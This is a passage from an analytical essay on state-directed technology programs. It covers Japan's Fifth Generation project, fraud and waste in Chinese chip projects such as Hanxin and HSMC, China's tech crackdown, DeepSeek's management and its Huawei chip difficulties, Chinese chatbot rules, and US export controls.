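Much of the praise comes from people with ties to the project. Uchida and Fuchi write in *Preface* that the organizers invited foreign researchers who had collaborated with ICOT to evaluate it. Shapiro compared the evaluation workshop to "well-orchestrated psychological warfare" against the two MITI officials present, because one speaker after another praised ICOT and urged them to extend its life. The evaluators' criticisms are more credible than their praise, since collaborators had good reason to withhold criticism. Some told the officials that investing so much in hardware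 had been a mistake. ICOT published the evaluations, whereas Iraq's nuclear scientists hid their delays from Saddam Hussein.

### The defense that it was basic research

The project's products may be the wrong standard for judging it. Nakamura and Shibuya (1996) argue in *Japan's technology policy* that the government was paying for basic research that would benefit the whole world, and that the project succeeded at this. They say that making Japanese industry more competitive was never the goal. Treleaven also calls the project a major success and argues that in 1982 there was no alternative to logic, because neural networks were "a good seven years away."

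The goals published in 1981 support only part of this defense. Okamatsu said that the government would limit its support to basic research and development, and he promised a prototype within ten years, not a product. But the planning committee expected in its report that fifth-generation computers would be in wide use during the 1990s. It predicted that they would approach human intelligence, translate languages and understand speech. The committee also wrote that the project would help Japan's computer industry and give the country bargaining power, so competitiveness was one of several goals.

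Later descriptions of the project give it a more modest goal. Ueda (2018), in *Logic/Constraint Programming and Concurrency*, describes the technical goal as developing "Parallel Inference technologies," and the project did well by that standard. Treleaven concedes that some of the forecasts about speech were too ambitious.

Stevens thinks many observers never decided whether they were judging basic research or product development. A negative result is not a failure in basic research, and the project produced a useful one. It showed that a complete computer system based on logic was possible, but not so much easier to use that people would switch to it. But a smaller project using ordinary computers could probably have tested much of the idea before anyone designed special processors.

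Treleaven's point about alternatives also doesn't justify the size of the commitment. Even if logic was the most promising approach in 1982, nobody knew whether it would work. The planners could have backed it more heavily than other approaches without designing every part of the system around it.

### Evidence from other Japanese consortia

MITI's mistake may have been organizing research through a consortium of rival companies. In *Research Consortia as a Vehicle for Basic Research*, Odagiri and colleagues (1997) find advantages in the arrangement. Japanese researchers seldom changed employers, so borrowing them for a temporary institute was an effective way to bring them together. The project also helped spread knowledge between companies. Odagiri and colleagues still doubt that it should be a model for later projects.

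Larger samples suggest that such consortia usually helped a little. In *Japanese Research Consortia* (1997), Branstetter and Sakakibara found that companies that often joined government-sponsored consortia spent more on research and got more out of it, partly because they learned from one another. Their later study, *When Do Research Consortia Work Well and Why?* (2002), compared members of about 145 consortia formed between 1980 and 1992 with similar companies that had not joined. It counted the companies' patents in each consortium's technologies before, during and after the joint research. In the strictest comparison, joining raised patenting by about 5 percent.

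Consortia did better when their members already worked on similar technologies and when the research was more basic. When the research was one standard deviation more basic, the ratio of later to earlier patents was roughly a third higher. This result depends on a survey of research managers, who may have remembered successful projects differently from unsuccessful ones. Budget size made little difference, which could mean that design matters more than money or that the spending data are poor.

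Central control had no clear effect in the study, so the decision to put researchers in one institute probably doesn't explain ICOT's disappointments. The measure of centralization covers features such as a central laboratory and tight administrative control, but not whether researchers tried one technical approach or several. Patents are also an imperfect measure of success, because a company can patent an invention that nobody ever uses. We therefore can't use the study to estimate how much early commitment to one approach harms a project.

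### Committing before anyone knows what works

The Fifth Generation researchers had most of what Hymans recommends for a weapons project: money, control over their methods, and a national goal they could be proud of. Outside evaluators also gave officials plenty of unwelcome news. The project still produced a system that few people wanted, because treating scientists well doesn't protect a project that commits to one approach too early.

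We can learn little about this risk from the nuclear record because everyone who started a bomb project after 1945 knew that a bomb could be built. The wartime projects started without that knowledge, and the only one that built a bomb during the war, the Manhattan Project, pursued several approaches in parallel. Japan's planners did not know whether any computer of the 1990s could reason like a person, let alone whether logic programming was the way to build one.

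A broader project would probably have missed the grandest goals too, since nobody had built a machine with humanlike intelligence by 1992. Early commitment better explains why so much competent work was of so little use outside ICOT. We can't tell from one case how often such commitments fail, and private companies make them too.

How a state organizes its AI work affects how much damage a wrong technical choice does. Japan's computer companies lent ICOT only some of their engineers and could keep working on ordinary machines, so ICOT's choice of logic programming did not commit the whole industry to it. The damage would have been greater if MITI had moved all the country's computer researchers into ICOT.

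MITI later planned another large program, Real World Computing. Treleaven remarked that replacing "logic" with "neural networks" throughout the Fifth Generation plan would make the two plans almost identical. He meant this as praise for the original. Neural networks eventually became the basis of frontier AI, but only after decades of progress in chips and data. A government that wants to lead therefore risks backing the right approach too early, which a follower can avoid by waiting until someone else has used the approach to build a model that works.

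## Fraud and false progress in China's state-backed chip projects

Unlike the Japanese officials who paid for a computer that few people wanted, the officials who funded some Chinese chip projects did not know what their engineers had built. China has spent heavily since the early 2000s to replace imported chips, and courts, ministries and journalists have worked out where some of the money went. Their findings offer a test of the hypothesis that rulers without independent vetting will be deceived.

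A chip project may deliver nothing because its engineers faked a result, because its managers stole the money, or because the work was too hard. These causes look much the same from outside, and they sometimes overlap. Neither an empty factory nor the jailing of a manager for theft proves that anyone lied about the technology.

### The Hanxin chip

In February 2003 Chen Jin, a professor at Shanghai Jiaotong University, presented the Hanxin 1 as a Chinese-designed digital signal processor, a chip that handles sound and images in phones and cameras. The government had been pressing scientists to create such a chip quickly, according to China Daily's *Chip scandal hurts high-tech push* (2006), which draws on reporting by the New York Times.

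The fullest account is *從「漢芯事件」看中國的科學腐敗* (Cao 2008), an essay on scientific corruption by Cong Cao, a researcher at the State University of New York. Chen knew how to test chips but not how to design them. In August 2002 he had his brother in the United States buy ten Motorola processors. Migrant workers sanded off the Motorola name, a packaging company printed the Hanxin logo in its place, and Chen built an MP3 demonstration around the chip. He also obtained false papers stating that Chinese organizations had designed, made, packaged and tested the chip.

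A panel of experts then certified the Hanxin 1 as a milestone that met advanced international standards. The panel included members of China's national academies and the head of the chip group in a state research program. Cong Cao points out that the panel could have exposed the fraud by testing the chip and comparing it with products already on sale. Xinhua's *Dean sacked for chip research fraud* (2006) reported that the official investigation found Chen had cheated the appraisers. Cong Cao writes instead that Chen got well-known experts to give false appraisals. On either account, the vetting was not independent enough to catch the fraud.

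Chen became a dean and won more than forty state research projects worth over 100 million yuan in total. He announced three more versions of the chip. Cong Cao thinks Chen hoped to use the money to hire people who could eventually design a real one.

People close to the project exposed Chen. Informants had first reported him to about forty central and local government departments, which ignored them. In January 2006 an exposé appeared on the internet. The university called it a fabrication and threatened legal action, but two ministries and the Shanghai government investigated, and the university dismissed Chen in May. None of the four Hanxin versions met its claimed specifications, according to IT World Canada's *Chinese researcher fakes chip*. The Hanxin 1 could not play MP3 files. The Hanxin 4, supposedly a dual-core chip, had a single core that came from another company. Chen had to repay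 government funds, according to The Register's *Chinese academic fired for 'faking' chip designs* (2006), but Cong Cao wrote two years later that nobody had prosecuted him.

Cong Cao compares this with South Korea, where the biologist Hwang Woo-suk faked his stem-cell research at about the same time. Hwang's university promptly set up an inquiry and announced its findings eleven days later, while the Chinese inquiry took about four months. South Korea's government had also given Hwang large sums, so officials in a democracy were fooled too. One pair of cases can't show that institutions in democracies are usually quicker to admit fraud.

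### Wuhan Hongxin

Hongxin Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (HSMC), founded in November 2017 in the Dongxihu district of Wuhan, was a far larger project. It planned to invest 128 billion yuan, or about $18.5 billion, according to Caixin's *Four Things to Know About China’s $18.5 Billion Failed Chip Champ* (2021). Chipmakers label their processes in nanometers, with smaller numbers for newer processes that fit more transistors on a chip. HSMC promised to start at 14 nanometers and move on to 7, with a capacity of 30,000 wafers (silicon discs that each hold many chips) a month. Even in early 2021, the best chip from China's largest chipmaker, Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC), was a 14-nanometer one.

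Much of what is known about the founders comes from an investigation by the Chinese business site 36Kr. The site later deleted the investigation, which Boyd translated into English in *Billion Dollar Heist*. The man who conceived the project called himself Cao Shan and carried business cards naming him as a vice president of TSMC. His real name was Bao Enbao, and he had only a primary school education. Li Xueyan, who later chaired the company, had sold liquor and traditional medicine.

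Their firm took 90 percent of HSMC in return for a promised 1.8 billion yuan, which it never paid, according to corporate records cited in the South China Morning Post's *China's semiconductors*. The district government paid 200 million yuan for the other 10 percent and then added billions more. HSMC had received 15.3 billion yuan by the end of 2019, according to Gan's *Out of bargaining chips*, another English version of the 36Kr investigation.

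The money helped HSMC gain credibility. In 2019 the company hired Chiang Shang-yi, a former head of research at TSMC, and engineers joined because of him. His reputation also helped HSMC buy an advanced chip-printing machine from ASML, whose inspectors called his team the best they had seen in mainland China. That assessment may well have been right, but it did not cover the company's owners. The machine arrived in December 2019, and a month later HSMC mortgaged it, still unused, to a local bank for 580 million yuan.

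The factory was badly built. Bao had obtained the drawings of an older plant and hired a contractor with no experience of chip factories. HSMC's engineers found that the floor was uneven and the ceiling too low for the ASML machine. Meanwhile, unpaid suppliers were complaining, and a court froze some of the company's land in a dispute with a contractor. In January 2020, construction workers who had not been paid stormed the district government's offices.

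Six months later, the district announced that 112.3 billion of the planned 128 billion yuan had never arrived. Chiang had already resigned and called his time there a nightmare. The local government took over the company in November 2020, and HSMC, which had not produced any chips, told its remaining staff to leave by March 2021. Caixin's *Idle Cranes, Unfinished Buildings Are All That’s Left* (2021) described several idle cranes and three unfinished buildings at the site.

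36Kr estimated that HSMC should still have had 12.4 billion yuan after paying its builders and staff, but it had little more than 10 million. 36Kr based the estimate on public records and interviews, not an audit, and deposits on undelivered equipment might explain part of the gap. 36Kr, not a court, called the project a fraud, and the theft is less well documented than the unpaid capital and the useless building.

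HSMC's engineers seem to have been genuine. One told the South China Morning Post that they lacked only money. Other projects failed without any sign of deceit. In Chengdu, the experienced American chipmaker GlobalFoundries closed its joint plant with the city after the plant had stood idle for almost two years.

### The Big Fund and Tsinghua Unigroup

The central government has its own chip fund, the China Integrated Circuit Industry Investment Fund, or "Big Fund," which dates from 2014 and has raised 680 billion yuan in three phases (Xiao, *Zhao Weiguo gets suspended death sentence*). In July 2022, the authorities began investigating several people connected with it, including its former president, Ding Wenwu, and Lu Jun, who had run its management company (South China Morning Post, *Another heavyweight involved in China’s chip independence drive comes under official investigation*). Six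 months later, the Communist Party expelled Lu for taking bribes, embezzling funds and abusing his power (Ann Cao, *Former China chip fund executive expelled from Communist Party for bribery, graft*).

The most detailed findings concern Zhao Weiguo, the former chairman of Tsinghua Unigroup, a state-backed company that received money from the fund. In May 2025 a court in Jilin province gave him a death sentence with a two-year reprieve. Qin (2025), in *Former Tsinghua Unigroup Chairman Zhao Weiguo Receives Suspended Death Sentence*, reports what the court found:

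| Conduct | Years | Amount (yuan) |
|---|---|---|
| Let an associate's companies buy property cheaply that Unigroup should have bought | 2018–21 | over 470 million |
| Gave associates profitable business or overpaid an associate's companies for services | 2014–21 | over 890 million |
| Had a listed company lease projects to an associate's company below the market price | 2019 | over 46 million |

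These crimes add up to about 1.4 billion yuan. Unigroup owed more than 200 billion yuan when it defaulted on a bond in November 2020, so the proven losses were less than 1 percent of its debt. Xiao suspects that the true waste and corruption were much greater, but even ten times the proven sum would be about 7 percent of the debt.

Unigroup collapsed mainly because Zhao had borrowed heavily to buy companies that did not earn enough to repay the loans. He bought two Chinese designers of phone chips and a majority stake in a network equipment business. The investments were bad or unlucky, and state lenders had encouraged them. Unigroup reportedly received 150 billion yuan from the Big Fund and a state bank in 2017 alone.

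Some of the illegal deals involved a construction project for the campus of Yangtze Memory Technologies (YMTC), which Unigroup had founded in 2016 and which became China's leading maker of memory chips. Zhao's associates profited from the buildings while YMTC's engineers developed a real product, and none of the court's findings concerned a fake chip. The case is therefore good evidence of corruption in China's chip program, but it does little to show that officials were deceived about the technology.

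### Why officials paid and why problems stayed hidden

Local officials had strong reasons to approve HSMC. The central government sets broad goals, and local governments compete to carry them out because visible results help officials win promotion. A rival district of Wuhan already had YMTC. Hubei province listed HSMC as a key project in 2018 and 2019, before it had made anything. An official can thus get credit when a project starts, and its failure may not become obvious until years later, after he has moved to another post.

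The district also couldn't judge the engineering. It relied on the usual signs of competence, such as a famous chief executive and an expensive machine, and HSMC used public money to acquire both. The Wuhan government boasted that the machine was the only one in mainland China able to make 7-nanometer chips. Caixin found others, including about ten at SMIC.

Other cities were more careful, and Bao failed to find backers in Guangzhou, Hefei, Chengdu and Nanjing before Dongxihu agreed to support him. But a swindler needs to fool only one government. If he approaches ten cities and each independently has an 80 percent chance of seeing through him, the chance that all ten refuse is only about 11 percent (0.8¹⁰). A single national funder with the same judgment would have only a 20 percent chance of being fooled, but it could lose far more money if it was.

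News of the problems spread slowly in both the Hanxin and HSMC cases. Jiaotong University defended Chen against accurate accusations. An experienced investor told 36Kr that when local governments discover fraud, they tend to absorb the loss and stop talking about it. After HSMC's collapse, China's planning agency warned that anyone who supported a project would be held responsible if it went badly wrong. The warning gives officials a reason to check projects before funding them, but also to hide the failure of projects they have already funded.

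These cases fit the hypothesis about vetting fairly well. In the Hanxin case, experts certified a chip that a simple comparison would have exposed, much as nobody checked Ronald Richter's fusion claim in Argentina. People in the industry doubted HSMC, but the district paid anyway. However, the victims were ministries and a district government rather than a dictator with frightened aides, and China had a relatively collective leadership when Chen presented his chip, so false progress evidently doesn't require personalist rule. We also can't infer from these cases how common such deception is, because successful frauds remain unknown.

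### What the same policy produced

China's chip policy also built companies that make chips in very large numbers. By early 2023, more than 67 percent of the Big Fund's money had gone to chip manufacturers such as SMIC and Hua Hong, according to Ann Cao. Citing company filings, Wen (2026) reports in *大赚28.5亿元！中芯国际，最新季度业绩公布* that SMIC ranked second in the world by 2025 sales among companies that make chips only for other companies.

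Unlike HSMC, whose site was empty, SMIC produces chips in large volumes. In the third quarter of 2026, its revenue reached $3.19 billion, a third more than a year earlier. Ifeng's *中芯国际三季度收入毛利率超指引，净利润环比下降10.6%* (2026) puts its monthly capacity at the equivalent of 1.117 million eight-inch wafers, with 97.3 percent in use. SMIC sold 3.03 million such wafers that quarter, about 43 percent more than the 2.12 million it shipped in a quarter of late 2024, according to the South China Morning Post's figure for that earlier quarter.

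These totals show little about the most advanced chips, however. Much of the recent growth came from the power, interface and memory chips that surround an AI processor. Manufacturers mostly make these on older processes of 28 nanometers and above, according to an analyst in Global Times' *Chinese chip giant SMIC's Q2 net profit jumps nearly 262%* (2026). SMIC also earned 90.8 percent of its third-quarter revenue in its home market, according to Ma's *SMIC’s Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates* (2026). American export controls push Chinese customers toward local suppliers, so strong sales do not prove that SMIC could compete as well in an open market.

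SMIC has nonetheless reached the 7-nanometer process that HSMC promised. In 2023 Huawei released a phone with a 7-nanometer processor made by SMIC, which in late 2024 was still the only manufacturer in mainland China that could make such chips. YMTC also produced flash memory chips with 64 layers of storage cells. The city of Hefei, which had not funded Bao, backed CXMT, which makes the working memory that computers use while running programs.

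### The price of waste

For scale, the money HSMC received equals about 2 percent of what the Big Fund has raised, though it came from a district government, not the fund. China was paying for many chip projects at once, and the failure of one did not stop work at the others. Some of HSMC's people also moved to companies that could use their skills. Chiang became vice-chairman of SMIC in December 2020, six months after he resigned from HSMC, and an engineer said that most of his former HSMC colleagues had found new jobs by March 2021.

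36Kr's reporters compare chips with solar panels and electric cars, two industries in which China had similar subsidies and scandals before it became a world leader. The comparison is encouraging for China but selective, because it includes only industries that succeeded. Nobody can say how much further China's chipmakers would have got if officials had spent the same money well.

So far, this kind of waste has made China's chip program more expensive but has not stopped it. It could stop a program that depended on a single project. If China had given all its money, imported machines and best engineers to HSMC, it could not have fallen back on SMIC. Lost time is also harder to replace than lost money. HSMC occupied hundreds of skilled people for a year or more. A rich country can absorb that loss when it is catching up over decades, but the loss would do much more harm in a race where leading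 companies release better models every few months.

### Could a model-building project fake its progress?

Relabeling is easier with AI models than with chips. A developer can take an open-weight model, train it a little further and give it a new name. Chinese hardware makers are still suspected of relabeling chips, too. In 2023 the company PowerLeader presented a "domestic" processor that looked like a rebadged Intel chip, according to Asia Business Daily's *Boasting of 'China's CPU'... "Unwrapped, It's Intel" Controversy*.

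Chinese AI companies have faced similar accusations. In November 2023 developers noticed that Yi-34B, a model from the Beijing startup 01.AI, had the same architecture as Meta's Llama, with two components renamed. The company restored the names. Using a published architecture is normal, and 01.AI said it had trained the weights itself, so this was mostly a failure to give credit. In July 2025 an anonymous group made the more serious charge that the weights of Huawei's Pangu Pro model were suspiciously similar to those of one of Alibaba's Qwen models. Huawei denied building Pangu by further training another company's model.

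Outsiders could examine both models because the companies had published the weights. Tracing a model's origin from its answers alone is harder, and outsiders cannot examine a model that a ministry keeps secret. A large technical fraud is therefore unlikely at an open-weight developer such as Moonshot and would be much more likely at a secret government laboratory.

A relabeled model would also be harder for its sponsor to detect than the Hanxin chip, because it would work. Officials could use it to translate documents or write code and have no reason to complain. Their only mistake would be to overestimate their own engineers. They might find out when foreign developers stopped releasing new models to copy, and by then the government might have spent years funding a research team that had never trained a model from scratch.

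An AI project could also hide stolen or wasted money more easily than HSMC did, because a failed training run leaves mostly computer files, whereas HSMC left a factory that visitors could photograph. Honest laboratories have failed runs too, so a failure does not prove fraud. To confirm that a run took place, a funder would have to inspect the saved copies of the model and the records of chip use, with help from experts whose careers do not depend on the answer.

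## China's crackdown on its technology firms and what followed for AI

While state funds were paying for HSMC and other chip projects, the Chinese government was restraining private technology companies, including some that now build leading AI models. The campaign ran from late 2020 to 2022. It came suddenly and hit some industries much harder than others, so economists have been able to estimate part of its cost.

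### What regulators did

In October 2020 Jack Ma, the founder of the e-commerce company Alibaba, criticized China's financial regulators in a speech. Ten days later, the authorities stopped the share sale of Ant Group, Alibaba's payments and lending affiliate. It would have been the largest share sale in history. The authorities then took measures against other companies.

| Date | Target | Measure | Main official reason |
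|---|---|---|---|
| November 2020 | Ant | share sale stopped | financial risk from online lending |
| February 2021 | internet platforms | antitrust guidelines | exclusive deals and other unfair competition |
| April 2021 | Alibaba | fine of 18.2 billion yuan ($2.6 billion) | abuse of market power |
| July 2021 | Didi (ride-hailing) | apps removed from stores days after its New York listing | data security |
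| July 2021 | tutoring companies | conversion to nonprofits, ban on raising capital | costs for parents and pressure on children |
| August 2021 | video games | about three hours a week for players under 18 | addiction |

Some of these reasons were sensible. An industry participant told AVCJ, a publication for investors, that Ant's main business was lending, so regulators should treat it like a bank. But the regulators also moved unusually fast. The antitrust guidelines went from draft to final in less than three months and took effect the day they were published.

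A lecturer at Leiden University, writing in a DigiChina forum, rejects the term "tech crackdown" because the campaign barely touched robotics, business software, chips or biotechnology. He also points out that official documents kept describing large technology companies as vital to China's development.

These measures changed what companies could sell and how safe founders and investors felt. None of them overrode engineers' technical decisions, the kind of interference that Hymans blames for slow nuclear projects. If the campaign harmed AI, it probably did so by reducing funding and people's willingness to start companies.

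### What the campaign cost

The best estimate comes from *When Platform Antitrust Chills Entrepreneurship*, by Rong, Sokol and colleagues. The paper uses data from 2020 to 2022 to compare 41 industries in which Alibaba, Tencent, ByteDance and other large platforms had been active with 127 in which they had not. Its difference-in-differences method subtracts the change in the second group from the change in the first, which removes the effect of anything that influenced both groups equally.

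After the antitrust guidelines, the number of venture investments per month fell by 22.66 percent in the exposed industries relative to the others, and the number of new firms fell by 17.37 percent. Most of the decline was in early-stage funding, which young companies use to experiment. New founders also moved away from business models that resembled those of the big platforms. An investor quoted in Bloomberg Businessweek's *China Comes For Its Tech Giants* (2021) had expected the rules to help startups, because investors would no longer fear that a giant might enter the same market.

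These are relative declines. In 2021, the campaign's most intense year, Chinese startups raised a record $131 billion in total, according to eMarketer. For example, if exposed industries go from 100 deals to 90 while the others go from 100 to 116, the exposed industries have fallen by about 22 percent relative to the rest (90/116 ≈ 0.78), even though the total has risen. Some investors may have moved their money to industries that officials favored. Venture investors put $8.8 billion into Chinese chip companies in 2021, compared with $1.3 billion into American ones. If money did move this way, the 22.66 percent figure overstates the loss to the economy as a whole.

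The campaign overlapped with a property slump and the pandemic. The slump and the pandemic's general effects should mostly drop out of the comparison, but lockdowns hit ride-hailing, travel and restaurants especially hard, and the large platforms were active in all three. The pandemic may therefore explain part of the estimated decline. American chip controls matter less here because they began in October 2022, near the end of the period.

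Extra Crunch's *VCS Unfazed by China Regulatory Changes* put the combined stock market loss for Chinese companies listed abroad at more than $1 trillion. This loss is harder to interpret because investors were also reacting to tension with the United States, which made it less certain that Chinese companies could stay on American exchanges.

The study by Rong and colleagues also doesn't measure AI research. *Innovation ecosystems theory revisited* (2025) notes that funding for Chinese AI companies fell significantly in 2019, so investors had already become more cautious about AI startups before the campaign. Ordinary regulation can also reduce investment. *The Short-Run Effects of the Cybersecurity Law on Venture Capital Investment* (Liu, Sengstschmid and Dou, 2024) used the same method as Rong and colleagues and found that China's earlier Cybersecurity Law caused a sizable drop in venture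 investment. So investors may have been reacting to uncertain rules, which democracies also produce, and not specifically to Xi's growing personal power.

### The government changes course

In August 2024 the antitrust regulator announced that Alibaba had completed its three years of "rectification," according to KrASIA's *China's "entrepreneurship for everyone" era ends as state sets agenda*. In February 2025 Xi met leading entrepreneurs in Beijing, including Jack Ma and Liang Wenfeng, the founder of the AI company DeepSeek. A law to protect and promote private business took effect in May.

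DeepSeek released R1, the reasoning model that made it famous, four weeks before Xi's meeting, so officials' new warmth toward private AI companies can't explain R1's success. Officials may instead have embraced these companies because one of them had just impressed the world.

The support also tied these companies more closely to the state. KrASIA describes government money taking over much of China's venture capital. State investors supplied 2 percent of DeepSeek's first round of outside funding but about 27 percent of its second, in October 2026, according to figures from The Information summarized by the Chinese technology site Zhidongxi. The second round raised 105.5 billion yuan, or about $15.8 billion. Company records cited in Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* (2026) confirm that the state-owned China Mobile and China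 Telecom took part. State shareholdings give officials another way to direct a company's research, though officials do not necessarily use it.

### How DeepSeek worked

Liang founded DeepSeek in 2023 with money from his hedge fund, High-Flyer (Griessel 2026, *Who Owns DeepSeek, The Chinese AI Company?*). The fund also gave him computers and people who knew how to use them. Trading firms profit from reacting slightly faster than their rivals, so they invest heavily in efficient data centers. By mid-2022 High-Flyer had more than 10,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips, then the most advanced in the world, according to CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*. It bought them during the crackdown, before the United States restricted their sale.

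DeepSeek is an unusual case because its founder was rich, so it did not need the early-stage investors who became more cautious after 2021. Its success shows that the crackdown did not make frontier research impossible, but founders without a hedge fund may have given up, and nobody can count the companies they would have started.

In *这份42页的PDF，确实很“梁文锋”*, Yao (2026) discusses two long interviews that Liang gave before DeepSeek became famous. Liang said the team behind the company's V2 model consisted of recent graduates, doctoral students on internships and people a few years out of university, none of them hired back from abroad. Researchers chose their own problems, and management moved resources to an idea once it looked promising. For example, one young researcher became interested in a different way for a model to handle attention, the process by which it relates words to one another.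 DeepSeek formed a team that spent several months getting the method to work.

A leaked transcript of a May 2026 investor meeting gives a similar picture. In it, Liang says that formal projects should take no more than half of employees' time, that nobody has performance targets, and that people seldom work overtime because research requires a relaxed atmosphere. Ifeng's *梁文锋3万字融资会议实录（金句版）* (2026) also quotes him as saying that his authority rests on consensus.

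The business site Huxiu, which published the full text, warns that software produced the text from a recording and that DeepSeek has not confirmed it. However, *梁文锋3小时44分钟闭门会聊了什么？* (Li and Wen, 2026) reports that investors said the meeting took place and the content is genuine. A founder asking for money has reason to flatter his own management, so the interviews from 2023 and 2024 are somewhat better evidence, though they too contain only his side.

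If these descriptions are roughly accurate, DeepSeek's researchers had about as much professional autonomy as Hymans would want. Liang also gave them a goal that appealed to national pride, saying that China should contribute original technology instead of only applying other countries' inventions. He created these conditions inside an autocracy, without a state plan. General Nie had similarly protected his experts inside Mao's China, but he had to shield them from politics, whereas DeepSeek was at first too obscure to need much protection.

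### The Huawei chip report

Officials took more interest in DeepSeek after R1. In August 2025 the Financial Times reported, citing three people familiar with the matter, that the authorities had encouraged DeepSeek to replace Nvidia's chips with Huawei's Ascend chips (Olcott and Wu, *Upcoming DeepSeek AI model failed to train using Huawei’s chips*, 2025). DeepSeek tried to train its next model, R2, on the Ascend chips but ran into persistent technical problems. Huawei sent a team of engineers to DeepSeek's office, but the training still failed. DeepSeek then went back to Nvidia's chips for training and kept Huawei's for inference, which means running a finished model to answer users. One person said that these problems were the main reason DeepSeek missed R2's planned launch in May.

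Switching chips is difficult because engineers write much of the training software for a particular kind of chip. They may have to rewrite it, find new errors and learn how thousands of unfamiliar chips behave together. People in the industry told Olcott and Wu that the Chinese chips were less stable than Nvidia's, exchanged data more slowly and had worse software. Chip failures disrupt inference less than training, because the developer can send a request to another chip, while a fault during training can interrupt the whole run.

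Other reporting supports parts of this account:

- ChinaTalk's *DeepSeek V4* (2026) translates an investigation by 36Kr, whose sources described a serious training failure in mid-2025 and said DeepSeek was adapting to different chips at the time.
- A social media account linked to the state broadcaster CCTV attributed the late release of V4, DeepSeek's next flagship model, to months spent reworking software for Huawei's chips, according to Bloomberg's *DeepSeek V4 delay shows shift to China chips, says CCTV account* (2026). The account praised this as a strategic choice.
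- Liu and Osawa (2025), in *DeepSeek Opts for Huawei Chips to Train Some Models*, reported that DeepSeek chose Huawei's chips for some training after the government had put pressure on technology companies.

The failed training therefore looks fairly well established, though every source with inside knowledge is anonymous and neither company commented to the Financial Times. It is less certain how much of the delay it caused. One of the newspaper's sources also blamed slow data labeling. In June 2025 TechNode (2025) relayed a report from The Information that American limits on Nvidia's H20 chip had held up the model and that Liang was unhappy with its performance. 36Kr's sources added that DeepSeek's staff disagreed about the direction of training and that some of Liang's demands were hard to carry out, which suggests that a founder can cause such problems without government involvement.

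The role of officials is the least certain part. "Encouraged" could mean a suggestion or a request that nobody dares refuse. Around the same time, officials were pressing the whole industry. They told companies to justify their orders of the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with American rules. *China Reconsiders U.S. AI Processors* describes a security review of Nvidia's chips, during which the authorities urged AI companies to buy Chinese ones. DeepSeek also had its own reason to cooperate, because it could not count on a supply of American chips.

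ChinaTalk argues that DeepSeek, more than any other Chinese laboratory, was expected to prove that Chinese chips could train a leading model, and that this "probably" led to the failed run and delayed V4 by months. That seems a reasonable reading of the evidence, and it would make the episode the closest counterpart in AI to Hussein Kamel's decision to replace Iraq's enrichment method. Both involved political pressure for a technical choice that the engineers might not have made on their own.

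Engineers could reverse the decision more easily at DeepSeek than under Kamel, who gave orders and threatened people with prison. DeepSeek abandoned the alternative to foreign chips when training on it failed, and ChinaTalk reports that it trained V4 on Nvidia's chips instead. In February 2026 a senior American official told Reuters that DeepSeek had used Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which the United States does not allow it to buy (*China's DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban*, 2026). Nvidia has called reports of such smuggling "farfetched," according to AFP. If the official was right, the Chinese authorities were willing to let DeepSeek use foreign chips once the alternative had failed.

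The work with Huawei may also help DeepSeek later. In September 2026 DeepSeek released software that lets its models run better on Ascend chips. Shan and Patel (2026), in *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis*, expect DeepSeek to rely mainly on Huawei by 2027 or 2028. TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans to train V5 model on Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) reports a plan to train the next flagship model on Ascend chips. If American chips are going to become unavailable anyway, a delay of some months might be worth accepting to gain a domestic supplier. The delay still sets DeepSeek back against its rivals, and the company's managers may not have been free to decide whether to accept it.

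### What chatbots may say

China also regulates the output of AI models. Rules in force since August 2023 require public chatbots to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid material that threatens state power or national unity. A company must pass a security assessment and register its algorithm before it offers such a chatbot.

A technical document from 2024 turns this into test scores. A model should refuse at least 95 percent of a set of forbidden questions and no more than 5 percent of a set of acceptable ones. The second requirement stops a company from passing the test with a chatbot that avoids every sensitive subject. Developers also have to sample each source of training data and reject it if more than 5 percent of the sample is illegal or harmful.

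Complying with these rules takes time and staff, and the rules make Chinese chatbots unreliable on subjects such as Tiananmen Square. But they apply only to models offered to the Chinese public, so researchers can run experiments without asking permission. They also let companies choose how to design and train their models. Chinese models came within months of the frontier while the rules were in force, which suggests that censorship has been a modest burden on mathematics, coding and other skills that matter for leading in AI. The burden could grow if officials began demanding tests of unfinished models or punishing researchers for what an experimental model wrote.

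### American chip controls

The United States has restricted sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China since October 2022 and has tightened the rules several times. These restrictions are the main alternative to Chinese politics as an explanation for China's lag in AI. The two explanations are hard to tell apart because either would leave Chinese companies with good engineers and disappointing models.

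In the leaked transcript, Liang attributes the gap with American companies mainly to computing power. He says DeepSeek has the equivalent of about 20,000 of Nvidia's H-series chips, which is a twentieth of what the American leaders use, according to Ifeng's summary. In Huxiu's summary, he also partly blames the shortage of skilled people on the shortage of chips, because researchers with fewer chips run fewer experiments and so learn less. Liang had a reason to stress this problem, since he was asking investors for money to buy computers, and a reason not to blame officials in front of a large audience. Still, his argument is plausible, because frontier developers spend most of their research computing on experiments.

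Huawei can't yet fill the gap. It planned to make 750,000 of its Ascend 950PR chips in 2026, and ChinaTalk estimates that American companies make the equivalent in a week, after adjusting for quality. In June 2026, Feng reported in *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China's AI self-reliance* that Chinese chips were handling inference well but still struggling with training.

Chinese companies have partly avoided the controls by renting Nvidia chips in other countries. A rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 is meant to stop this. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that sellers now need a license to supply advanced chips to a data center anywhere if they know the center will provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China.

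"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An Nvidia H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit equals about 760 of them. DeepSeek's reported stock is roughly 26 times that size. Data centers can't get around the limit by splitting a customer's work between linked sites. Those that already serve Chinese companies above the limit have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a license. The rule also requires licenses for exports of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for some American-owned buyers.

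The rule could widen the gap between Chinese and American models if it slows new releases. Kimi K3.1 Pro was already about two months behind when it came out. If Moonshot lost access to such data centers entirely and needed a year instead of six months to produce its next major model, it would be about 14 months behind just before that release, instead of eight. Smaller updates would reduce these figures, and Moonshot might get licenses or find other chips.

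### Two readings of the episode

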